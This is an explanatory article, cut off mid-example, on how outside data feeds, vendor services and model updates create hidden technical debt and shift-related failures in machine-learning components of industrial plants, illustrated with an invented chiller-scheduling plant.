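# How Outside Data and Online Services Affect the Safety of Industrial Systems That Use Machine Learning

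## Industrial systems with learned components and the outside data they use

Factories, power grids and chemical plants depend on computers that measure physical conditions and adjust equipment in response. For most of their history, these computers followed rules that engineers had written and used measurements made on site. Many now include models fitted to data by machine learning, and some of those models need information from elsewhere, such as a weather forecast, an electricity price or a result from a vendor's data centre. If that information is wrong, late or missing, the equipment can behave differently even though nothing at the plant has broken.

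Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices. In its 2023 security guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes building automation and transport systems in OT, along with industrial control systems. A learned component is a part of such a system whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data instead of from written rules. Outside data are any data the system uses that are produced or delivered by a party the plant operator doesn't control. Readings from a thermometer that the operator owns and maintains are inside data, even if the thermometer is several kilometres away. Settings that a cabinet in the plant room receives from its manufacturer are outside data.

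### Control loops, safety functions and the levels of a plant

Most industrial control uses control loops. A sensor measures a property such as the temperature of water in a pipe, a controller compares the reading with a target called the set-point, and an actuator such as a valve or motor acts to reduce the difference. Loops can be nested so that the result of one becomes the set-point of another, and NIST gives their cycle times as ranging from milliseconds to minutes. A slow calculation that uses an outside forecast can therefore determine the set-point of a fast loop that has no internet connection of its own.

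Hazardous plants also have equipment used only for protection. A safety function is an action, such as an automatic shutdown, that brings equipment to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. In chemical plants and refineries, a safety instrumented system typically performs this function, using its own sensors, logic unit and final switches or valves. According to NIST, designers historically kept this system physically and logically separate from ordinary control, but some modern products combine the two and let them exchange information. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. Engineers grade how dependable a system must be using safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives traffic lights as an example of a system that could require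 level 1, and electronic flight controls as one that would need level 4.

The Purdue model sorts a plant's computers by how close they are to the physical process. The examples of learned models in the table come from guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, issued with partner agencies in December 2025.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of learned models |
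|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | None as a rule; the devices produce data for training |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers for one machine or process cell | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory control for one process or line | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble |
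| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management and archives of plant data | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Workflow tools, language models, analysis of exported plant data |

NIST recommends firewalls that let only adjacent levels communicate, so that a machine on Level 4 cannot reach Levels 2, 1 or 0 directly. Under that rule, a forecast from the internet has to pass down one level at a time. The rule restricts which machines can connect but does not check the data they send, so a wrong temperature that follows the permitted path reaches Level 2 just as a correct one would.

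### Three roles for a learned component

How much a wrong output matters depends a good deal on what stands between the model and the equipment, and in the advising role that is a person. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances supply and demand on the electricity grid, uses a learned forecast of solar generation called Quartz Solar, from the non-profit Open Climate Fix. According to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025), control-room engineers see a most likely value with a 10th and a 90th percentile, up to 36 hours ahead, and use the forecast to help decide how much reserve capacity to buy. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the closing report on the development project, reports that the operator's own 2021 model missed national solar output by an average of 650 MW in forecasts up to two hours ahead,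 compared with 233 MW for the best early version of the new model and 190 MW for its successor.

A learned component can also choose set-points, which conventional controllers then hold. Merck KGaA's site in Darmstadt, Germany, uses software called etaONE in this way to coordinate the chillers, cooling towers and pumps of a network that circulates more than 20 million cubic metres of chilled water a year. PharmTech's *Merck KGaA Reduced Cooling Energy by 21% Through AI Use* (2026) reports a 21% saving in cooling electricity within three months, and says the software went from a first test run to full autonomous operation in two weeks. The companies in the research project behind it had aimed for 15%, according to *AI control makes industrial cooling more energy efficient*, an article on a German energy-research portal. PharmTech mentions pressure readings and "environmental variables" as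 inputs at Darmstadt. The developer, etalytics, lists third-party weather and energy-market data among the inputs of the platform in general.

In the third role, the model's output controls the equipment directly. At a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators of one distillation tower used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. A machine-learning controller now makes those adjustments. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, and the control-equipment maker Yokogawa trained it on a simulator using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a reward. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months. In early 2022 it ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement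 learning in control of a chemical plant*, part of coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, quotes the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura as saying that by 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years without model-related problems. Sakura mentions only process data, not weather or price feeds, so the tower is an example of direct control but probably not of dependence on outside data.

The same product can have more than one role. *Validate and Enable Machine Learning in Industrial AI* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at two cement factories that recommends set-points to staff and has an option to send them directly to the plant's controls. Switching on that option removes the human check without changing the model or its data, so an assessment of the advisory version would no longer cover the system the plant is running.

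### Five routes for outside data

Outside data can enter an industrial system as live model input, training data, configuration, the result of a remote computation, or an update to the model or its software. These routes differ mainly in how long an error stays in the system and how easily anyone on site can see it.

Live input is the most familiar kind of outside data, and typically includes weather forecasts, electricity prices and satellite images. NESO's solar forecast uses weather predictions from the Met Office and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), images from the European satellite agency EUMETSAT, and generation data from the services PVLive and pvoutput.org. Satellite navigation signals are also live input, but they are easy to overlook because the receiver looks like any other local instrument. Many installations use them to set their clocks, and mobile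 machinery uses them to find its position. A model that aligns readings by their timestamps depends on the clock as much as on the readings. Even correct time can cause trouble. NESO's developers handled the seasonal clock changes by working in universal time, but then found that small pieces of code broke in a leap year. A bad live value usually disappears when the next good one replaces it, but that doesn't undo what the equipment did in the meantime.

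An error in training data lasts longer, because it stays in the fitted model until someone retrains it. Outside training data usually comes from weather archives, market records and data that a vendor has pooled from other customers. Developers can easily mistake such data for measurements when it is the output of another model. For example, the solar generation figures behind the British forecast are estimates modelled on more than 1,000 sites, as Open Climate Fix told pv magazine. NESO found that the national estimate did not equal the sum of the regional ones, so the developers built a separate national model.

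Configuration covers values that somebody enters once and rarely looks at again, such as alarm limits, equipment ratings, tariff tables and permitted ranges. They often come from a manufacturer's data sheet or a vendor's setup service. In the cement system of Zou and colleagues, the vendor and the customer agree on an accepted range for each sensor signal. The learned model calculates the suggestions while readings stay within range, and conventional control logic takes over when they don't. A badly chosen range therefore changes which of the two is used, even if both work correctly. NIST lists unauthorized changes to alarm thresholds among the incidents that could damage equipment or endanger life.

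With remote computation, the plant sends its readings to an outside service, which returns a finished answer. Phaidra (2024), a vendor of control software, describes how its cloud service calculates set-points for a chilled-water network at the West Point, Pennsylvania site of the American company Merck (not Merck KGaA) and writes them into the local building system. The network has a capacity of 60,000 refrigeration tons, or about 211 MW of cooling. Staff may find these set-points harder to check than a live weather forecast, which they can compare with the weather outside and which the plant's own model still has to turn into a decision. A set-point is already the decision, and staff may not see the inputs behind it. An operator can also come to depend on remote computation unintentionally because, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out, some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need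 an internet connection to work.

Frequent updates conflict with normal practice in industrial engineering. OT equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for ordinary IT, and NIST advises both vendor and user to test a software change thoroughly before installing it. *Key Safety Challenges for the IIoT* (2017), a white paper on internet-connected industrial equipment from the Industrial Internet Consortium, an industry group, makes the same contrast. It says many OT systems remain almost unchanged after installation because any significant change requires a new round of verification, whereas IT users expect frequent changes. Learned components tend to be updated frequently, as IT software is, often for good reasons. The second version of NESO's solar model cut the average error by 29%, partly by using ECMWF data alongside the Met Office's. The update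 therefore also added an outside data supplier.

### A cooling plant that runs on a forecast

An invented plant makes the mechanism easier to follow. Its chemical reactors give off heat, and a set of chillers removes that heat by circulating cold water. The cooling load in kilowatts is

load = 2,000 + 150 × T,

where T is the outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius. At 20 °C the load is 5,000 kW and at 30 °C it is 6,500 kW. The plant keeps 200 kW of running capacity in reserve on top of the load it expects. Running every chiller all day would be safe and expensive, so a learned model schedules them. It needs a forecast because a large chiller takes time to reach full output, and a thermometer on the roof gives only the temperature now. For the moment, suppose that the model has learned the formula exactly.

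At six in the morning, a weather provider publishes a forecast of 28 °C for one o'clock and 30 °C for two. A server on the plant's business network, Level 4, downloads the forecast and sends it through a buffer network to the scheduling model on Level 3. The model calculates a load of 6,200 kW for one o'clock and adds the reserve to get 6,400 kW. The same steps give 6,700 kW for two o'clock. The chillers scheduled to be running at one are 300 kW short of the two o'clock figure, so the model schedules another to start early enough to reach full output by two. At the scheduled time, the supervisory system on Level 2 sends a start command to the chiller's controller on Level 1. The controller confirms that water is flowing and that none of the chiller's protections has tripped, then switches on the compressor motor at Level 0.

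Nobody has checked the number 30 at any step. The chiller's controller checks whether the machine can start safely, but it has no information on whether the plant needs it. If the file had contained 25 instead, every step would have worked just as well and the extra chiller would have stayed off.

Outside data and services can reach the same plant by the other routes too. The model learned the formula from archived weather and past loads, the chiller capacities in its configuration come from the manufacturer, and the company that supplied the scheduler could run it in its own cloud or send a retrained version next month.

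### What the label "not safety-related" leaves out

Engineers call equipment safety-related when a safety function depends on it. The chiller scheduler is not safety-related, because the reactors have a separate shutdown system, with its own temperature sensors, that stops the chemical feed when a reactor gets too hot, whatever the schedule contains. The scheduler therefore has no safety integrity level, and its weather feed may get little scrutiny.

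This separation is sensible, and Sakura gives it as the key principle at Yokkaichi, where alarms and interlocks stayed active throughout and "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". But separation does not control how often the barrier has to work. The National Academies committee defines safety risk by both how often harm occurs and how severe it is. No shutdown system works every time, so a plant that has to shut down more often, for example because of cooling shortages, runs a higher risk with the same protective equipment.

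The Industrial Internet Consortium gives a similar example involving heating. Analytics predict a building's heating needs and energy costs, then adjust the set-points of its boilers purely to save money. An out-of-range message could make a boiler hot enough to explode. An error in the other direction could let the pipes freeze, and a high-temperature cut-out would not prevent that. A cost optimiser can create hazards that the designers of a plant's protective equipment did not consider.

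Separation can also be less complete than the drawings show. Suppose the chiller manufacturer's data sheet supplies both the capacities in the schedule and the limit for the low-cooling alarm. One wrong entry would then both cause a cooling shortage and suppress the alarm. A model that only gives advice can still affect safety. In tests on past data, the solar forecasts from NESO's project allowed almost 100 MW less reserve. That reduction is much of the economic case for a better forecast, but it also leaves less to fall back on if the forecast or one of its data feeds is badly wrong.

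In the cooling plant, a forecast that was too low would first leave the chilled water slightly above its set-point. The reactor temperature would then rise slowly, and the shutdown would come last. Operators might well have time to start another chiller by hand, but whether they did would depend partly on how soon they thought to check the weather feed.

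## How data dependencies build up hidden technical debt

An engineer could probably connect the cooling plant's scheduler to a weather feed in a few days, but keeping that connection trustworthy for the next ten years is a much bigger job, and project budgets often leave it out. Software engineers call this kind of postponed work technical debt, a metaphor the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A team that takes a shortcut to finish sooner has in effect borrowed time. The interest is the extra work that the shortcut adds to later changes until somebody does the job properly. Taking the shortcut can still be the right decision.

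In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied the metaphor of technical debt to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that a system with a learned model has all the maintenance problems of ordinary software, plus others that arise because data affect what the system does. Much of this debt is hidden, so future costs and risks build up without anyone tracking them. It lies in the connections between parts of a system, while programmers mostly inspect and test the parts themselves. A compiler can list the other code that a program needs, but few tools do the same for data dependencies, where a model relies on an input signal behaving as it did during training.

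Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. Such a system also needs extensive configuration, much of which records exceptions in the data. In their examples, the logs of one input are wrong for a few days in September, another input does not exist before October, and a third is unavailable in live use and needs a substitute. Similar exceptions build up at a plant whenever someone replaces a sensor or changes a tariff.

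### Entanglement

A learned model combines its inputs, so a change in one can alter how the model uses the others. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also apply the principle to learning settings and the choice of training data.

A small regression shows how it happens. Suppose the scheduling model has two inputs. One is the weather provider's forecast for two o'clock, F. The other is Y, the temperature that the plant's own roof thermometer measured at two o'clock the day before. The provider is too cautious and forecasts only half of any change from one day to the next, so F is always midway between Y and the temperature that actually occurs, T. Three days of records might look like this:

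| Day | Yesterday's temperature, Y (°C) | Today's temperature, T (°C) | Cooling load (kW) | Cautious forecast, F (°C) | Corrected forecast, F (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 5,600 | 22 | 24 |
| 2 | 24 | 30 | 6,500 | 27 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 | 5,900 | 28 | 26 |

The engineers fit a formula of the form load = a + bF + cY, using the cautious forecasts. The result is

load = 2,000 + 300F − 150Y,

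which reproduces all three loads exactly. On day 3, for example, it gives 2,000 + 8,400 − 4,500 = 5,900 kW. The negative weight on Y looks like a mistake, since a hot yesterday does not reduce today's cooling load. It is there because T = 2F − Y, so the model needs the thermometer reading to undo the provider's caution.

Now suppose the provider corrects its method, so that F equals T, and the engineers refit the model to the corrected forecasts. They get

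load = 2,000 + 150F + 0Y.

The weight on the thermometer has gone from −150 to 0 because another company improved a different input. Nobody at the plant touched the thermometer, and the chillers and reactors behave as they did before.

The slogan is not always literally true. In a linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, changing one input need not affect the weight on another. But the inputs to an industrial model are rarely uncorrelated, because temperatures, electricity prices and cooling loads all depend on the weather. A real model may also have hundreds of inputs and no weights that a person could interpret. In practice, an engineer has to retest the whole model to find out the effect of changing one input.

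### Inputs that change and inputs that add little

The engineers in this example at least knew about the correction and refitted the model. Sculley and colleagues call an input an unstable data dependency if its behaviour changes over time, either because it comes from another model that somebody updates or because a different team owns it and can change it at any time. A commercial weather forecast usually meets both descriptions.

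If the provider makes its correction without telling anyone, the scheduler will apply the old weights to the new forecast. On day 3 the forecast is correct at 26 °C, and the model calculates 2,000 + 7,800 − 4,500 = 5,300 kW. The true load is 5,900 kW, which the plant scheduled correctly when the old forecast was two degrees too high. With the corrected forecast, the plant is 400 kW short even after using its 200 kW reserve.

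The error is 150 kW for each degree of difference between today's temperature and yesterday's, so a day only 1.4 °C cooler than the one before uses up the reserve. On a day warmer than the one before, the error has the opposite sign and the plant merely runs more chillers than it needs. Staff might therefore first see a few days of slightly high electricity use, which few people would treat as a safety warning. Sculley and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which a model is trained on a badly calibrated signal and a silent correction to that signal then makes the model's output less accurate. They suggest keeping a fixed copy of the signal until someone has checked the new version, but this is harder to do with a weather forecast than with a lookup table.

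Other inputs create risk while contributing almost nothing. After the refit, the roof thermometer has a weight of zero, but the program still asks for its reading. If the thermometer fails and the reading is missing, the scheduler may produce no load figure at all, because in most numerical software zero times a missing value is still a missing value. Sculley and colleagues call this an underutilized data dependency, and they distinguish four ways in which one can arise:

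- A legacy feature was useful once, but newer inputs have made it redundant, as with the thermometer.
- Bundled features come in as a group. If the provider sells temperature, humidity, wind and cloud cover as one package, the engineers may test the package and keep all four.
- Some features bring a very small gain in accuracy. An input that cuts the average error by 2 kW is hardly worth another supplier in a plant that keeps 200 kW in reserve.
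- Correlated features move together although only one of them is a cause, and many learning methods give both of them credit.

Correlation is probably the most dangerous of these for a plant. Suppose that in the training records the midday electricity price, P, in euros per megawatt-hour, was always three times the temperature, because air conditioning pushes up demand on hot days. A model that credits both inputs equally would learn

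load = 2,000 + 75T + 25P,

which is exactly right at 30 °C and €90. If new solar farms later bring the midday price down to €50 on a 30 °C day, the model calculates 5,500 kW for a true load of 6,500 kW.

The recommended test is to retrain the model without one input at a time and see whether accuracy drops. This would find the thermometer, but it would not show whether price or temperature drives the load, because either one alone predicts the load perfectly in the old records. An engineer can settle that question by knowing that reactors and buildings respond to heat and not to prices. The test can also make a useful input look unnecessary. A second weather forecast may add almost nothing to accuracy and still be valuable as a backup if the first one fails. It would be better to keep that forecast outside the model, where the loss of either feed does not stop the calculation.

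### Debt on the output side

A model's predictions can have users that its developers do not know about. Sculley and colleagues call these users undeclared consumers. This happens easily when a system writes predictions to a file or log that others can read, because engineers under time pressure use whatever signal is easiest to get. Firewalls between plant levels restrict access to some extent, but a site's data archive exists so that many programs can read it.

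Suppose the cooling plant's maintenance planner has found the predicted load in the archive and uses it to decide which chillers can be out of service each afternoon. The scheduling team then changes the unit from kilowatts to refrigeration tons to suit a new display. It updates every program on its list, but the planner's software is not on it. On a 30 °C day, that software treats a load of about 1,850 tons as 1,850 kilowatts and lists most of the chillers as available for maintenance. Undeclared consumers can also create feedback loops, in which a model's output influences its own inputs.

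A correction cascade begins when a team needs a model for a slightly different problem and trains a small correction on top of an existing model instead of building a new one. Suppose the scheduling model has always calculated 300 kW too much, which nobody minds because the error is on the safe side. A sister plant's true load is 500 kW lower at every temperature, so its engineers compare the first plant's model with their own records and learn a correction of −800 kW. Their schedule is then exactly right. Later the first plant retrains its model and removes the 300 kW error. The sister plant still subtracts 800 kW, so its schedule is now 300 kW too low. If it keeps the same 200 kW reserve, it is 100 kW short. Sculley and colleagues warn that such cascades can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any one model more accurate makes the system as a whole worse. Teams can avoid this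 by giving the original model an input that identifies the site, or by building a separate model.

The same retraining could also cause trouble at the first plant, because of a fixed threshold. People often set by hand the prediction value that triggers an action, and that value may no longer suit the model after an update. Suppose the plant's regular chillers can deliver 6,200 kW, enough for a 6,000 kW load plus the reserve. Because the old model's predictions were 300 kW too high, staff set the standby chiller to start when the prediction passed 6,300 kW. On a 28 °C day, the true load is 6,200 kW and the retrained model predicts it correctly, so the standby chiller stays off and the plant has no reserve. No alarm would sound, because the regular chillers can still meet the load. At 28.6 °C, the load would be 6,290 kW, the standby chiller would still be off, and the plant would be 90 kW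 short.

### Evidence from later studies

Sculley and colleagues drew on their experience and reported no measurements. In *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018) later examined seven real projects and identified 12 challenges. They note that data pipelines commonly change, add or remove fields, or go out of use, and that keeping a live system up to date with these changes takes a lot of work. They also point out that building on a model trained by someone else adds a dependency on that model, which may change. Two of the projects were close to industrial uses, though neither controlled any equipment. One predicted how much oil and gas a well would eventually yield, and the other produced weather forecasts intended to improve predictions for wind turbines.

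Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, listed 34 possible causes of debt in machine-learning code and kept 30 after refining the list with a focus group. They rated 24 of these as highly relevant, and 14 of the 24 concerned preparing data before training. The ratings are judgements of relevance, not counts of failures, but they agree with the wider literature. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper about AI in companies, reports that several earlier studies found that data, integration and operations cause more of the difficulty in deployment than modelling does.

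The broadest survey so far is *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, a July 2026 manuscript by Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues. They searched four databases for work published since 2015 and found 1,351 results, which they narrowed to 60 studies by removing duplicates and screening titles, abstracts and full texts. Two team members independently read the studies and marked passages that described something like debt. The team then merged 101 initial labels into 31 types of debt. The table lists some of these types and how many of the 60 studies report each.

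| Type of debt | Studies, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Data debt, including unstable data dependencies | 27 |
| Glue code | 18 |
| Inadequate testing | 17 |
| Configuration | 12 |
| Undeclared consumers | 6 |
| Entanglement | 4 |
| Correction cascades | 4 |

These figures measure how often researchers write about a problem, not how often it occurs or how much damage it does. Tukur and colleagues caution that a rarely reported debt may still be severe. The evidence for some types is also weaker than it appears, because the 2015 Google paper is one of the 60 studies and accounts for one of the four on entanglement and one of the four on correction cascades. The review defines a correction cascade as any fix that causes a new defect elsewhere, whereas the term originally meant a model trained to correct another model. Judging by their titles, at least five of the included studies use machine learning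 to find debt in software, which is a different subject.

The review also links the debts to 6 safety concerns and 12 security concerns. The safety concerns are explainability, robustness, transparency, bias, hostile manipulation of data, and poor performance on unfamiliar inputs. Tukur and colleagues took these from other literature on AI safety and matched them to debts by their own reasoning, rather than by tracing accidents back to debts. For example, they connect data debt with poor robustness, which seems reasonable. All six concerns are properties of models or threats to them, not physical hazards such as a loss of cooling. Undeclared consumers appear only under security, mainly as a problem of unauthorised access, although the maintenance planner shows how an authorised user could cause a safety problem. The list of related debts in one security guideline still includes a note to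 double-check it.

Very little of this evidence appears to come from industrial plants. The review does not break its 60 studies down by type of application, but only one appeared at an industrial engineering conference, a 2023 paper by Wang, Schuster and colleagues on managing technical debt in industrial machine learning. Tukur and colleagues count it among the studies that report data debt, entanglement and undeclared consumers, which is some evidence that these problems occur in industry. They also offer 34 guidelines for reducing debt, which they say nobody has yet validated in industrial use.

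### From online advertising to physical plant

Sculley and colleagues drew their original argument from web services, using examples such as spam filters, product pages and the choice of which advertisement to show. Four of their 17 references are about online advertising. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. None of their examples involves machinery that could injure someone.

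Entanglement affects models in industrial plants too, because it follows from the mathematics of fitting a model. Separate ownership is a bigger problem for a plant than for a large company whose teams share data. Those teams can agree on requirements for the data, and Sculley and colleagues recommend that upstream sources meet service targets that take the consuming system's needs into account. A plant that buys the same forecast as thousands of other customers is unlikely to get such an agreement. But plants also have advantages. The relation between outdoor temperature and cooling load depends on buildings and chemistry, which usually change more slowly than what people click on, and engineers often know in advance which inputs should matter.

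A plant that tests every software change thoroughly, as NIST advises, is less likely to accumulate half-abandoned experiments. But this testing does not stop an upstream source from changing, and it makes technical debt slower to remove. Removing an unused input might take an afternoon in a web service, but in a plant it could require a new round of verification, which gives the operator a reason to leave the input in place. The problem is worse because OT equipment stays in service for so long that the people who knew the reason for the weight of −150 or the threshold of 6,300 kW may have left by the time either causes trouble.

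The debt metaphor fits physical harm least well. A financial debt has a borrower who agreed to it and an amount that falls due, whereas the people near a plant's reactors may bear the risk of a shortcut that a programmer at another company took. The consequences also tend to appear differently. An advertising system makes a huge number of small decisions, so a worse model soon lowers revenue, and its owner can test a new version on a small share of visitors first. The cooling plant has only one cooling system, and its reserve hides small errors, so a schedule that is 190 kW too low has no visible effect. The operator could build up technical debt for years without anyone noticing a problem, then have a shortage on the first day the error exceeds 200 kW.

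Sculley and colleagues admit that technical debt has no "strict metric" that a team could track over time, and that working quickly does not prove a team has little debt. Eleven years later, Tukur and colleagues still list the lack of standard measures as a gap. This lack matters more in a plant than in an advertising business because functional safety relies on estimates of how often equipment will fail, and there is no accepted way to express the effect of an undeclared consumer as a failure rate. The idea of debt is therefore more useful for finding weak points than for calculating risk.

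The 2015 paper provides questions, rather than a metric, for a team to assess its own system. They include how precisely the team can measure the effect of a change, whether improving one signal makes others worse, and what all the system's direct and indirect data dependencies are. For the cooling plant, the direct dependencies are the weather provider, the chiller manufacturer's data sheet and perhaps the scheduler's vendor. The indirect ones are harder to list, because the weather provider probably relies on satellites, national weather services and models run by others, and may not tell its customers when it switches sources.

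## When the data source or the world it describes changes

A learned model can start making errors even if nobody has changed it and no equipment has failed. The provider may have changed how it produces the data, or the world that the data describe may have changed. These cases can look alike in a plant's records, but they need different repairs.

Let s be the state of the world that matters to the plant, such as the outdoor temperature at two o'clock this afternoon. Let m be everything the provider does to turn that state into a number, including its instruments, its equations and the units in the file it sends. The plant receives

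x = m(s).

The plant needs to know an outcome, here the cooling load, which depends on s and not on x. But nobody knows s in advance, so the engineers fit a model that goes from x to the outcome. (A real forecast also has random errors, which this notation leaves out.)

Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, express the input to an image classifier in almost the same way, where s is the content of a scene and m covers things like the camera and the lighting. They use the term measurement shift for a change in the measuring system that a model can overcome by recovering the features it used before. A typical case is a hospital whose scanner differs from the one that produced the training images.

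### Three changes and what each does to a fixed model

When a provider revises its source, m changes. The same weather now produces a different x, so a fixed model gives a different answer. The change can happen overnight and affect every later value.

The second possibility is a change in how often each state s occurs, which statisticians call covariate shift. A model that is right at every temperature stays right however many hot days there are, but a model that is wrong at some temperatures will be wrong more often if those temperatures become more common. Suppose a model is accurate on most days but predicts 250 kW too low on days above 30 °C. If such days make up 5% of the training summer and 20% of a later one, the plant runs short four times as often, even though the model, the provider and the error at each temperature have not changed.

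New conditions can also fall outside the range of the training records. Some learning methods, such as decision trees, predict by averaging similar past cases, so they can't predict a load above the highest one on record. If the hottest training day was 30 °C, such a model predicts at most 6,500 kW at 34 °C. The true load is 7,100 kW, so the plant is at least 400 kW short after using its reserve. A straight-line model would predict this load correctly, but only because load rises linearly with temperature in this example.

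Finally, the relationship between s and the outcome can change, which is called concept shift. If the plant installs another reactor that gives off 400 kW, the load becomes 2,400 + 150 × T. The old model's predictions will then be 400 kW too low every day, even if the forecast is perfect and the weather is ordinary.

Much of the literature classifies shifts by the statistics of inputs and outcomes, not by their cause. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), for example, lists both faults in a system's own hardware or software and heavier rain or fog as causes of covariate shift. A plant that buys its data needs to know the cause to decide whether to call the provider, collect more records or look for a change on site.

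### A better forecast and a less safe plant

The silent correction in the earlier two-input example caused an error that varied from day to day. A constant fault has a simpler effect. Suppose the cooling plant's forecast has always been 2 °C too warm, so that x = T + 2. The engineers don't need to know this. They fit a line to past forecasts and loads, and the result allows for the fault:

load = 1,700 + 150x.

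This is the true formula with x − 2 in place of T. The provider then finds and corrects the fault, so that x = T, but the plant keeps the old model.

| True temperature (°C) | True load (kW) | Old forecast (°C) | Prediction from old forecast (kW) | Corrected forecast (°C) | Prediction from corrected forecast (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | 22 | 5,000 | 20 | 4,700 |
| 28 | 6,200 | 30 | 6,200 | 28 | 5,900 |
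| 30 | 6,500 | 32 | 6,500 | 30 | 6,200 |

The forecast is now perfect, but the model still subtracts 2 °C to cancel the old error, so it predicts 300 kW too little at every temperature. The reserve covers 200 kW of that, which leaves the plant 100 kW short and less safe than it was before the forecast improved.

Any unannounced correction that lowers the forecast by more than about 1.3 °C exceeds the reserve. If the old forecast had been 2 °C too cold, correcting it would only have wasted electricity. The provider can't be expected to know which effect a correction will have on each customer. By the provider's own measure, the forecast error has fallen from 2 °C to zero, and anyone who only reads the temperature is better off.

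The plant's records are ambiguous too. Before the correction, a forecast of 30 °C corresponded to a load of 6,200 kW, and afterwards it corresponds to 6,500 kW. A new 300 kW heat source inside the plant would have had the same effect. A roof thermometer can separate the two explanations because it measures the actual outdoor temperature, s, after the fact. If the gap between forecast and thermometer has gone from 2 °C to zero, the source has changed. If the gap is still 2 °C, the engineers should look for a cause inside the plant.

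Refitting the model to corrected forecasts would restore the original formula here, but retraining does not always work. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) explains how a better upstream model can make a downstream model perform worse even after the downstream model is retrained. In one example, the upstream model predicts a position for each data point and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. More accurate positions make the boundary between the classes more curved, so a straight line separates them less well. In another example, the downstream model could represent the new boundary but would need more training data than it has to learn it.

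Eastwood and colleagues propose a repair that needs no new outcomes. They store a summary of how the model's internal features were distributed in training. When the source changes, they adjust the network until the features have that distribution again. On images, this generally worked better than earlier methods. A crude version for the cooling plant would add 2 °C to each forecast if forecasts now averaged 2 °C lower than in the records. But this assumes that the weather has not changed. In a summer that really was 2 °C hotter than the training period, the same procedure would subtract 2 °C from correct forecasts and cause the shortage it was meant to prevent.

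### Units, timestamps and formats

A change of unit or format is also a change in m. If the plant had trained its model on Fahrenheit and the feed switched to Celsius, the model would treat a reading of 30 °C as 30 °F, or about −1 °C. It would then predict roughly 1,800 kW instead of 6,500 kW. An error that large is dangerous if undetected, but even a simple limit on plausible values would probably stop it.

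Smaller changes are harder to notice. The provider's first forecast for this plant was 28 °C at one o'clock and 30 °C at two. Suppose the provider starts labelling each value with the end of the hour instead of the beginning, so that the plant reads the one o'clock temperature as the value for two o'clock. Even a model with the exact formula would then schedule 6,400 kW for a load of 6,500 kW. Every number in the file is still a believable temperature. In the evening, when the air is cooling, the same mislabelling makes the plant schedule too much, so the average error over a day could be close to zero.

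Rounding matters less but still uses up reserve. If the provider drops the decimal place, 30.4 °C becomes 30 °C and the prediction falls by 60 kW. This alone causes no shortage, but it leaves only 140 kW of reserve for anything else that goes wrong. Retraining cannot undo the error, because the decimal is no longer in the data.

### What weather-model upgrades do to models that depend on them

Weather services often improve their models, and each improvement changes m for all their customers at once. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (Primo, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) describes three major changes to the German weather service's short-range forecasting system. In 2017 the service adopted a new way of using observations to set the model's starting conditions. In May 2018 it made the grid finer and extended the area the model covers. In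 February 2021 it replaced the model with one that uses a triangular grid.

A new forecast grid is a format change that can also alter the temperature forecast for a site. Users commonly take the forecast from the grid point nearest to their site, and the new nearest point may be in a different place or at a different height. Air typically cools by about 0.65 °C for every 100 m of height. If the new point is 200 m higher and nobody adjusts for it, the forecast temperature drops by 1.3 °C and the cooling plant loses 195 kW of its 200 kW reserve.

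Weather services have the same difficulty with their own products. They correct systematic errors in raw forecasts by comparing past forecasts with station measurements, and this correction is a learned component that depends on an upstream model. Primo and colleagues studied how to train such a correction when the upstream model has changed partway through the records. They aimed to predict the probability that the hourly wind gust at each of 170 German stations would exceed 25 knots (46 km/h), 3 to 21 hours ahead.

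Primo and colleagues trained one neural network on records from December 2010 to the end of 2019 and another only on records since the 2017 change, then compared them on forecasts for 2020. For the 2021 replacement, they compared a network trained on records from March 2017 to June 2022 with one trained on only about the last 16 months of those records, testing both on July 2022 to June 2023. They marked the changes with indicators, extra inputs that switch from 0 to 1 at each major upgrade. The longer records generally gave slightly better results despite the upgrades, and they concluded that the indicators seem to work well.

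The cooling plant shows why an indicator can help. Let v be 0 before the provider's correction and 1 after it. The model becomes

load = 1,700 + 150x + 300v.

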